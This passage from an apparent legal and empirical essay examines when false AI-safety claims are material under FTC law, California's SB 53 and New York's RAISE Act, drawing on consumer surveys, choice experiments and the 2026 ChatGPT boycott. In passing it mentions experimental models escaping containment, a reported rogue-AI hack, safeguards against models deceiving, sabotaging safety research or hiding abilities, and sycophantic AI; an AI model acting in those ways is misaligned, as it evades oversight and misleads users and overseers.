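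An AI company could try the same tactic. The better a plaintiff shows that subscribers worry about catastrophic risk, the more easily the company can argue that they knew the risk when they subscribed. This argument would work against a complaint that the company failed to mention that advanced AI is dangerous, but much less well against a complaint about a specific false assurance. A subscriber can know that experimental models sometimes escape without knowing that the monitoring the company described on its website was switched off.

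### False statements under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws that directly address false statements about catastrophic risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, forbids companies that develop frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" posed by those models or about how the companies manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with," their safety frameworks.

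The California rule applies to statements made in a tweet, at a hearing or in a private letter to an official, and does not mention advertising, consumers or sales. The intended audience therefore matters much less than it does under deception law. Three of the sample claims would usually fall within the rule, because testing for dangerous capabilities, withholding a model without safeguards and containing experiments are ways of managing catastrophic risk. The mission claim might too, but it is so vague that the state would struggle to prove it false.

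In return, the rule gives companies a defense that the FTC does not offer, exempting a statement "made in good faith and ... reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly but carelessly announced that its sandbox was secure could still be liable, because the statement must also be reasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Forlini.

As first signed in December 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. That rule was narrower than California's because it required knowledge and did not cover speeches and interviews. The amended Act contains a "Prohibition on False or Misleading Statements" that applies to all frontier developers, according to Davis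 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

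### What "materially" means without a purchaser

SB 53 prohibits "materially" false or misleading statements but does not specify to whom they must matter. An AI company might ask a court to adopt the consumer test, under which a false safety claim would be lawful if it made no difference to buyers. That reading would defeat much of the statute. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Customers may never see those summaries, so a lie in one could rarely affect a purchase. It seems very unlikely that the legislature meant to allow such lies.

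"Materially" could instead describe how far the statement departs from the truth. The legislature uses the word in roughly that way elsewhere in SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In these phrases the word means substantial and does not refer to an effect on anyone's decision. This reading still needs a standard for deciding which errors are substantial. If a company reports 400 safety tests when it ran 390, the difference is probably trivial, unless the ten missing tests were the only ones for biological weapons.

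The most natural standard is whether the truth would matter to the people the law is meant to inform. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also mentions "collective safety" among its purposes. On this view, a false statement is material if the truth could change how officials or the public respond to the danger.

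In cases about lies to federal officials, the US Supreme Court treats a statement as material if it had a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body that received it. The definition of materiality in *Philip Morris* would also cover statements to policymakers, since it includes decisions about a "matter" as well as a transaction.

The choice of audience could decide a case. Suppose a developer announces that none of its experimental models escaped during the past year, when one did. The model did no damage, and the company shut it down within an hour. Most subscribers would probably keep their subscriptions if they learned the truth, but an official counting such incidents would have been badly misled. The announcement would be materially false under SB 53 if officials are the relevant audience, but it might well be immaterial under the FTC's test.

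SB 53 may also help plaintiffs who sue under older laws. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence that reasonable people care about safety claims, much as the court in *Kwikset* used the statute on "Made in U.S.A." labels. But the labeling statute concerned words on goods for sale, while SB 53 protects the public whether or not anyone buys anything. A judge might reasonably conclude that the legislature thought the truth of such claims mattered to voters and officials and had no view about subscribers.

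California's attorney general may not have to prove that the statement was material to consumers. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as fraudulent ones, and the state can often use it to pursue a company that has broken another law. If a court allowed that for SB 53, the state could base its case on the breach of SB 53.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

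In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because the model had reached the high level for cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan, the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

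OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

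Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, which made the company's conclusion harder to accept.

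Most of this dispute does not depend on what "materially" means. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so if the Midas Project's reading is correct, the missing safeguards were themselves a violation. Materiality would matter only if the state also accused OpenAI of making a false statement about its compliance. OpenAI could then rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which seems to fit an honest disagreement over ambiguous wording.

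Ambiguity would protect OpenAI less in an FTC case. Under the Deception Statement, if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC would still have to show that the safeguards mattered to buyers, but that would be easier than for most catastrophic-risk measures. GPT-5.3-Codex was on sale, and customers used it to write and change their own software, so they had an obvious reason to care whether it might deceive them.

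The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. Forlini found that OpenAI had not assigned the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework when it released the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. That framework has a category for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied.

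*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face. The law's ban on false statements could still apply to what a company says about its containment measures, because the ban does not depend on whether an incident falls under the rest of the law. But when the California Attorney General sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public, the complaint's caption cited the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The judge will not need to interpret "materially" in SB 53 unless the state relies on that law to show an unlawful practice.

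## What surveys and experiments show about consumers

### Why people say they chose a chatbot

A court deciding whether a false safety claim would affect what consumers buy might start with consumers' stated reasons for choosing a product. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven AI products for *Beyond Benchmarks*, asking them to rate the importance of nine possible reasons for adopting each product they used on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT users gave its interface the highest average score (4.06), followed by its speed (3.86) and its fit with their work (3.83). Claude users rated fit with their work highest (3.84), followed by answer quality (3.80). Users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, rated word of mouth highest (4.02).

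None of the nine reasons concerned privacy or the developer's safety practices. The closest was agreement with a product's policy on what content it blocks, which was the top reason among the 26 Grok users. Awan and colleagues suggest that Grok attracts people who find other chatbots too restrictive. Those buyers could see strict safeguards as a drawback.

An AI company could not fairly use these scores to argue that buyers rank safety low, because respondents had no chance to rank it. The FTC rejected Kraft's rebuttal surveys partly because they gave respondents too few answers to choose from.

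The open-ended answers are a little more useful because people could write anything. When 170 respondents described the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 22 percent complained of invented facts and 15 percent of censorship. Neither catastrophic risk nor the developer's conduct was among the ten most common themes, but a question about a chatbot's limitations gives people little reason to mention either. The survey's respondents were also unusually heavy users, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Only 237 of them provided the comparisons between products.

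Awan and colleagues also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor, and roughly 15 percent said they would stop using AI tools. Answers to the same question about a broken safety promise would be better evidence of materiality than importance ratings, but no published survey appears to have asked it. Users were almost equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 82 percent of respondents used at least two products, so switching would be easy. A minor consideration might therefore decide which product they choose.

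*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey with a larger and more representative sample of 1,999 American adults who had recently used an AI assistant. Respondents ranked the companies they trusted most, and 59 percent of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT put Claude higher. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Trust clearly doesn't decide which assistant most people use, though it may for some. Of Claude's own users, 76 percent placed it among their three most trusted products, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but did not use it. Zou could not tell whether trust had led people to use Claude or using Claude had led them to trust it.

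The clearest sign that a developer's values affect some choices comes from a weak source, a poll of newsletter readers who chose to respond. eWeek's *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here’s Why)* reports that 46 percent of 3,143 votes went to Claude and 25 percent to ChatGPT. Readers who explained their votes mostly praised Claude's coding and writing, but some mentioned ethics, and one wanted "a company that cares to try for good outcomes." eWeek did not count how many gave ethical reasons.

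Price weighs heavily against any such concern. In a PSE Consulting survey of 4,250 people in four countries, reported by The Paypers, 43 percent would choose a free AI shopping assistant whose recommendations advertisers influence, and only 27 percent would pay for an impartial one. Advertisers' influence directly affects the advice a shopper gets, so people who won't pay to avoid it seem unlikely to pay for safeguards that mainly protect others. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports that 71 percent of American adults would not pay extra for AI assistant features at all. But many people pay nothing for AI, and a safety claim could still decide which free chatbot they use.

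### Why worry about AI does not prove an effect on purchases

Polls regularly find that Americans worry about AI and want companies to handle it carefully. YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (April 2026) found that 76 percent of 1,082 adult citizens thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide instructions for making weapons, while 7 percent thought they should. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

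Neither question asked about a purchase. A person gives up nothing by telling a pollster that chatbots shouldn't help people make weapons, but leaving ChatGPT might mean losing saved conversations or a tool she likes. If she distrusts every AI company equally, her distrust gives her no reason to prefer one over another.

A consumer may want the government to deal with AI risks so that she doesn't have to think about them when she shops. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The question is close in subject to the testing claim, but a person can support the rule without intending to read the results. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) gives some support to this possibility. It reports a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles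 in four countries and divides users into four groups by their preferences. The largest group was uninterested in the principles and left oversight to regulators.

Meanwhile, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). This growth doesn't prove that worry has no effect on behavior, though an AI company would cite it as proof. Worried people may choose the developer that seems most careful, or keep sensitive files away from an agent. False assurances might even be one reason people overcome their worries and start using AI. A plaintiff also can't assume that worry explains why the other half of adults stay away. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center found that most non-users simply weren't interested.

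Zou found that more than 80 percent of AI users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on their conversations. People who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history, and this knowledge predicted tool use better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people don't act on a worry because they lack information, and a false safety claim would deprive them of it.

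Polls about worry are evidence that a subject interests the public. The survey that Judge Deahl accepted in *Earth Island* went further, because respondents said they wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers. A comparable poll for AI would have to ask whether people want to do business with developers that control their experiments.

### Choice experiments on AI assistants

Choice experiments avoid some of these problems because people have to give up one thing to get another. No published experiment appears to have varied whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, keeps its safety promises or has a good safety rating. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on privacy, security and public benefits.

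In Zou's experiment, each respondent chose six times between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. To estimate how much people valued each feature, Zou divided its effect on the likelihood of choosing a plan by the effect of a one-dollar price increase. Promising no human review raised the likelihood by 11.6 percentage points and each extra dollar lowered it by about one point, so people valued the promise at about $11 a month.

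| Feature | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | (used as the measure) | 38% |

These values are good evidence that consumers can care about facts they cannot observe while using a chatbot, such as whether a contractor later reads their questions, which does not change the answers they get. A false claim about human review would probably be material on this evidence alone.

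The experiment gives less reason to think that a safety claim about biological weapons is material to consumers. People valued the absence of human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, so they seem to have been protecting themselves. Safeguards against biological weapons don't protect a subscriber any better when her task is sensitive. The choices were also hypothetical, so the dollar figures are a better guide to the relative importance of the features than to what people would pay.

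Two other recent studies tell us less about safety. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) is a registered choice experiment with about 5,000 planned participants, and the features it lists are type of provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. They did not know which model they were using, so a developer's reputation could not influence them. They liked models that the researchers had trained further on users' preferences, although this training also made the models more flattering. Buyers may therefore favor what feels good in a conversation over qualities that would serve them better in the long run.

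### Bidding for a label against data leaks

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gave 610 participants a choice between two baskets of products, valued in coins that converted to real money at 50 to the dollar. The standard basket was worth 20 coins and the AI-personalized one 35. To get the personalized basket, participants had to submit personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak would raise a later price by 30 coins.

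Before a second round, participants could bid up to 30 coins for a label that would remove the risk of a leak. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this method, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them, because a lower bid cannot reduce the price they pay.

Participants could always avoid a leak by taking the standard basket, which was worth 15 coins less, so the label could not be worth more than 15 coins. Yet people who had used the AI system bid an average of 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) for the label, while non-users bid 13.6. Among participants who knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, which made the expected loss 9 coins, AI users still bid 17.3 coins.

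Erlei and colleagues see the high bids as evidence of strong demand for transparency about privacy, but their comparison group gives reason for doubt. Its members faced the same financial loss from a random surcharge, with no data leak, and bid about as much to avoid it. Most of the bids may therefore have been insurance against losing coins. The average bid was also close to 15, the middle of the permitted range, where a confused participant might bid.

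The decisions about whether to use the AI system are better evidence. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the system, whether they faced a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent used the system if they faced a surcharge, compared with 42 percent if a leak would reveal their preferences and 34 percent if it would reveal their age, gender and income range.

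Catastrophic risks are also hard to quantify, so a vague fear of them might deter people in the same way, and a false assurance might bring them back. That would count as an effect on a consumer's conduct. But participants in this experiment had their own data leaked and paid the higher price themselves, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to a vague danger that would fall mainly on strangers.

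### Security labels, certificates and trust

An older experiment is closer to the threshold claim because it concerned a promise about a company's future conduct. In *Security Update Labels*, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019) proposed labels for internet-connected household products that would state how long the manufacturer guaranteed security updates and how quickly it would fix a known flaw. They tested the idea on more than 1,400 people using conjoint analysis. In this type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary products, and researchers estimate how much each feature affected their choices.

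For a product that people considered a high security risk, the length of the update guarantee accounted for 31 percent of the choice, at least twice as much as any other feature. For a lower-risk product, it accounted for 20 percent. People also preferred repairs within 10 days to repairs within 30. So consumers can take a technical promise seriously when they see it while choosing and can easily compare it across products, but AI safety frameworks aren't presented at that point or in a form that allows comparison.

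The percentages depend on which features and options the researchers included, so they cannot be applied to chatbots. The study also doesn't separate selfish from unselfish motives. Updates protect both the owner's home and strangers, because attackers can take over insecure devices and use them against others, as in the large Mirai attacks of 2016. The guarantee influenced choices more for the riskier product, which suggests buyers were thinking mainly of themselves.

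Harvard Business Review's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025) reports a similarly favorable result for AI. Research with 3,268 consumers found that features such as privacy and auditability could raise adoption of a product by up to 63 percent. That figure is the best case, and much of the gain may have come from privacy rather than auditability, which is closer to a claim about safety testing.

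Results for certificates are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that manages people's investments, cites a survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used such software called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, but it also cites experiments in which labels had no effect on trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another that found no increase. A court should therefore be cautious about treating a high importance rating as proof that a certificate, or a similar claim, changes what people do.

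Trust may also affect how people use an AI agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, each asked about nine tasks from a set of 45 that an AI agent might perform. People who trusted the agent more tended to favor automating the task more. This is a correlation, and trust in an agent to book a flight may have nothing to do with its developer's controls on dangerous experiments. The finding is still useful to a plaintiff who argues that a false assurance led customers to give an agent more access.

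### Paying for benefits to other people

Most of these experiments offered participants a personal benefit. The closest parallel to a claim about catastrophic risk may be a claim that an AI system uses less energy, because the benefit is spread across everyone, so the buyer gets almost none of it. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, a 2022 paper on personal AI assistants, reports that people would pay for an assistant whose workings they could understand, but not for an environmentally friendly one. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a Japanese experiment in which consumers valued transparency over both performance and sustainability.

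This is the best experimental evidence against the materiality of catastrophic-risk safety claims, and it fits the prediction that buyers have little selfish reason to care about a danger they share with everyone. But it is only an analogy, and people may find an engineered pandemic, which could kill them, more frightening than a data center's electricity use. An average near zero is also consistent with a minority caring a great deal. And buyers sometimes pay more because of how or where a product was made, as eBay bidders did for American-made screen protectors in Kong and Rao's study.

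### How a materiality survey for court works

A plaintiff who found this evidence too indirect could commission a survey about the disputed claim. IMS's *Best Practices for Materiality Surveys in False or Deceptive Advertising Cases* (2025), a guide from a firm that conducts such surveys, lists several methods. Researchers can ask people to rate the importance of a feature, as Kraft did with calcium. They can ask why people bought a product, or whether a statement would change what they would pay or how likely they would be to buy. They can also run a choice experiment.

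The most convincing of the simpler designs has a test group and a control group. Researchers recruit people who might buy the product and assign them to the groups at random. The test group sees material containing the disputed claim, and the control group sees the same material with the claim removed or corrected. Both groups then say how likely they are to buy. Some people would buy whatever the material said, and others never would, but random assignment puts similar numbers of both in each group. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their answers is probably due to the wording.

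Researchers also have to avoid giving away the survey's purpose. If the questions keep mentioning biological weapons, people may exaggerate their concern. IMS recommends starting with open questions about what the material said, then narrowing to the disputed subject.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar design, which randomly assigned 2,610 people to use a flattering AI system with no label or one of three labels. A label that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference. A warning about flattery reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, and a warning about its effects reduced it by 0.11. Both reductions are small. With a drop of 0.15, the average person who saw the warning was less inclined to return than about 56 percent of those who saw no label. The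 warnings also did little to reduce the influence of the system's advice. A warning about an escaped experimental model might have even less effect than one about a system that flatters the user, though people could also find the escape more alarming.

### A survey on a broken threshold claim

The following survey and its numbers are invented. Suppose the FTC sues a developer that broke its threshold claim by releasing a dangerous model after its own reviewers had found the safeguards inadequate. The FTC's expert recruits 1,500 adults who pay for a chatbot or expect to do so within six months, and assigns 500 to each of three groups. Each group sees a product page with a price, a list of features and several short statements about the company, and the pages are identical except for one of those statements.

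| Group | Statement about dangerous models | Would probably or definitely subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company does not release them until safeguards are adequate | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Correction | The company released this one although its reviewers found the safeguards inadequate | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Silence | None | 285 of 500 (57%) |

The difference between the claim and the correction is 12 percentage points, but part of it could be due to chance because the groups are samples. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500), or about 6 points. The true difference is therefore plausibly between 6 and 18 points, and the expert can be fairly confident that the wording mattered. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would have been almost 14 points, and a 12-point difference would have been weak evidence that the wording mattered.

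The third group complicates the case because the share of people who subscribed was only 3 percentage points higher with the claim than with silence, a difference within the margin of error. The company would argue that its promise had no effect and that people were reacting to the bad news in the correction. It could add that the law generally lets a seller stay silent about such news, as the chocolate makers did, so the fair comparison is between the claim and silence.

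The FTC would answer that buyers who saw no statement may have assumed that companies hold back dangerous models, and that the false claim confirmed this assumption for buyers who saw it and gave them a reason not to check. In *Kwikset*, the California court asked what buyers would have done if the label had been accurate, which supports comparing buyers who see the claim with buyers who see the correction. The FTC has no settled rule on which control group to use, so a careful expert would use both one that sees no statement and one that sees the correction.

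The 12-point figure is also a net effect. Perhaps the correction put off 16 percent of people but attracted 4 percent who wanted a model with fewer restrictions. This is plausible because Grok's content policy is popular among its users. If equal numbers had moved in each direction, the survey would have found no difference, even though the claim would have affected many people's choices. To test for this, an expert could have the same people choose between several products and look for groups with opposite preferences.

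The company would also object that people who say they would cancel often don't, and that the survey gave every participant a statement few subscribers ever see. The comparison between groups partly answers the first objection, because people in all three groups may overstate what they would do, and some of that exaggeration cancels out. But the correction may still make people angry enough to say they would cancel, and that anger may fade before the next bill. Data on actual switching after news about AI companies' conduct is a useful check on this.

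Because materiality covers conduct as well as purchases, the expert should also ask people what access they would give the product to their email, files and passwords.

### How few affected buyers can be enough

Courts have not set a minimum share of buyers whose choices a claim must affect to be material. The FTC's rule that a claim need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers concerns the second element of deception, not materiality. IMS suggests borrowing the standards courts apply to surveys on whether an advertisement is misleading, where they look for a share that is "not insubstantial." One commentator it cites writes that courts "almost always" accept net figures of 15 percent or more, and some have accepted less.

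The imaginary survey's 12 percent is slightly below that benchmark, but the benchmark counts people who misunderstood an advertisement, and changing a purchase is a much larger effect. With a fall from 60 to 48 percent, the developer would lose a fifth of its likely subscribers. Kong and Rao found that removing a "Made in USA" claim reduced sales of Gorilla Glue by only 2 percent, and a company might well care about even a loss that small.

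A survey could easily miss an effect that small. Measuring a 2-percentage-point difference with a margin of error of 2 points would require roughly 4,600 people in each group. An AI company therefore can't prove a claim is immaterial just by surveying a few hundred people and finding no significant difference. It would also have to show the survey was large enough to detect an effect that mattered.

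The share also depends on whom the court counts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has 10 million subscribers and 5 percent of them saw its promise before they signed up. If the promise changed the decisions of 12 percent of those who saw it, it affected 60,000 people, which the company would describe as 0.6 percent of its customers. The 12 percent figure is the better measure of materiality because the test concerns a claim's likely effect on people who encounter it. The 0.6 percent figure would matter more when the court decided how much the company should pay.

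## What consumers did when AI companies' conduct became news

People who say in surveys that they would leave a company often stay. At the end of February 2026, firms that track app use could observe what ChatGPT's users did after OpenAI signed a contract that angered many of them.

### The weekend of February 28

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon instead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Altman said the agreement contained the same core restrictions Anthropic had demanded. Users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" anyway, and some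 posted guides to moving to Claude.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published daily estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday. Over the previous 30 days, the average daily change had been 9 percent. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in those 30 days, a steadier comparison because it doesn't depend on a single Friday.

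US downloads of ChatGPT, which normally grew by about 2 percent a day, rose 14 percent on Friday, then fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775 percent on Saturday and doubled on Sunday, while five-star reviews fell by half.

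Two other firms, Appfigures and Similarweb, also found a jump in Claude's downloads but disagreed about its size. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reported Appfigures' estimate that Claude's US downloads rose 88 percent on Saturday and passed ChatGPT's that day for the first time. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reported Similarweb figures in which ChatGPT was still ahead on Sunday, with 312,210 downloads to Claude's 185,510. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by almost 4 percent that day, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell.

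### How many people moved

Sensor Tower did not say how many people the 295 percent increase represented. If 20,000 Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on an ordinary day (an invented number), 79,000 did so that Saturday, which would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. In a survey that ended five days earlier, 44 percent of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 6 percent said they used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

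Claude's percentage gains look large partly because it started with a small audience. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. By Similarweb's figures, the 69 percent jump in Claude's downloads on Sunday was an increase of about 76,000.

The number of people using ChatGPT barely changed. Daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday but were only 2 percent below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 percent on Monday.

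The boycott's organizers, a group called QuitGPT, claimed a much higher figure of more than 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. But that figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared the news online, as well as those who had cancelled. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up less than 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

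Uninstalling an app is a weak form of leaving because it doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using the website. Downloading a free app is an even smaller commitment. Still, a person who replaces one free chatbot with another has chosen between products.

### Other reasons to try Claude

Claude was becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 42nd in Apple's app store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and it had reached the top 10 by the time of the contract. Fast Company (2026) suggested that the advertisements may have started the surge. Anthropic had also released a feature that let users import their saved history from another chatbot, which made switching easier.

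Similarweb put Claude's US downloads for the week at about 20 times their January level, but warned that the dispute might not be the only cause. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the app-data firm Apptopia's brief on February's figures, attributed Claude's success mainly to a better product and to campaigns promoting the app.

Publicity alone could also have drawn people to Claude, since a week of headlines will attract curious people who have no opinion on autonomous weapons. Even Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained more downloads than usual that weekend.

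None of these explanations accounts for the uninstalls. A Super Bowl ad three weeks earlier might persuade someone to try Claude, but it would not make people delete ChatGPT the day after OpenAI announced its contract, or leave thousands of one-star reviews. The timing is good evidence that the contract itself changed some people's behavior.

Users who left ChatGPT had mixed reasons. Some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". For some users, deleting ChatGPT may have been more a protest against Trump than a judgment about AI.

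### Whether the change lasted

Sensor Tower's June review, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), reports that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about 200 percent above the app's average. Many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to move to Claude. But Claude led in daily downloads only from March 1 to 5, and ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a smaller margin than before March.

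ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier and still 132 percent higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). These comparisons exaggerate consumers' anger, because an app that gained users over the year also has more people who might delete it.

Apptopia's estimates of daily US users cover a longer period. The table combines its March, April and May briefs on the seven leading chatbot apps.

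| Month in 2026 | Claude's share of daily US users | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's share more than doubled in March, when its daily users rose 167 percent. Apptopia's head of research said the increase looked "like a step function, not a trend line". That pattern fits a sudden cause, such as the dispute, better than the gradual product improvements Apptopia had credited a month earlier.

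ChatGPT's share shows no such break at the time of the boycott. It fell by about 3 percentage points in each of February and March, and it had already dropped from 57 percent in August 2025.

Many new Claude users kept using ChatGPT too. In May, 66 percent of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58 percent in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. But Apptopia's next brief found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after the download than in the 30 days before. In the other three pairings it studied, people spent more time in their original app after downloading a second chatbot.

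### Whether paying customers moved

Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28 percent on the Friday of the dispute and a further 25 percent on Saturday, according to Sensor Tower. That is a 60 percent increase in two days, so some people paid for a subscription rather than only downloading the free app.

Card records make the dispute look less important. Indagari, which analyzes purchases by about 28 million US consumers, found that the steepest rise in Claude's new subscribers came from late January through February (EMARKETER, *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, 2026). That period includes the Super Bowl and the standoff with the Pentagon, but almost none of the time after OpenAI's announcement. Another firm's card data show the upturn starting around the end of 2025 (Frommer, *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on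 AI*, 2026). In March, OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic.

Claude kept gaining paying consumers after a spike in March, even as the news faded. By mid-May, it had about 75 percent more than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Nelson (2026) estimates in *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%* that Claude's app revenue reached a record $92 million in May, even though downloads had peaked in April. ChatGPT's app revenue was $287 million.

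These figures describe who joined Claude, but not who stopped paying OpenAI. No firm appears to have published a count of cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions, so there is considerably better evidence that the dispute influenced free users than that it influenced paying ones.

### From military contracts to catastrophic risk

Some users left ChatGPT because of what OpenAI had agreed to do for someone else, even though the contract did not change the answers ChatGPT gave them. Their leaving is evidence, from behavior rather than a survey, that people don't choose a chatbot only for what it does for them.

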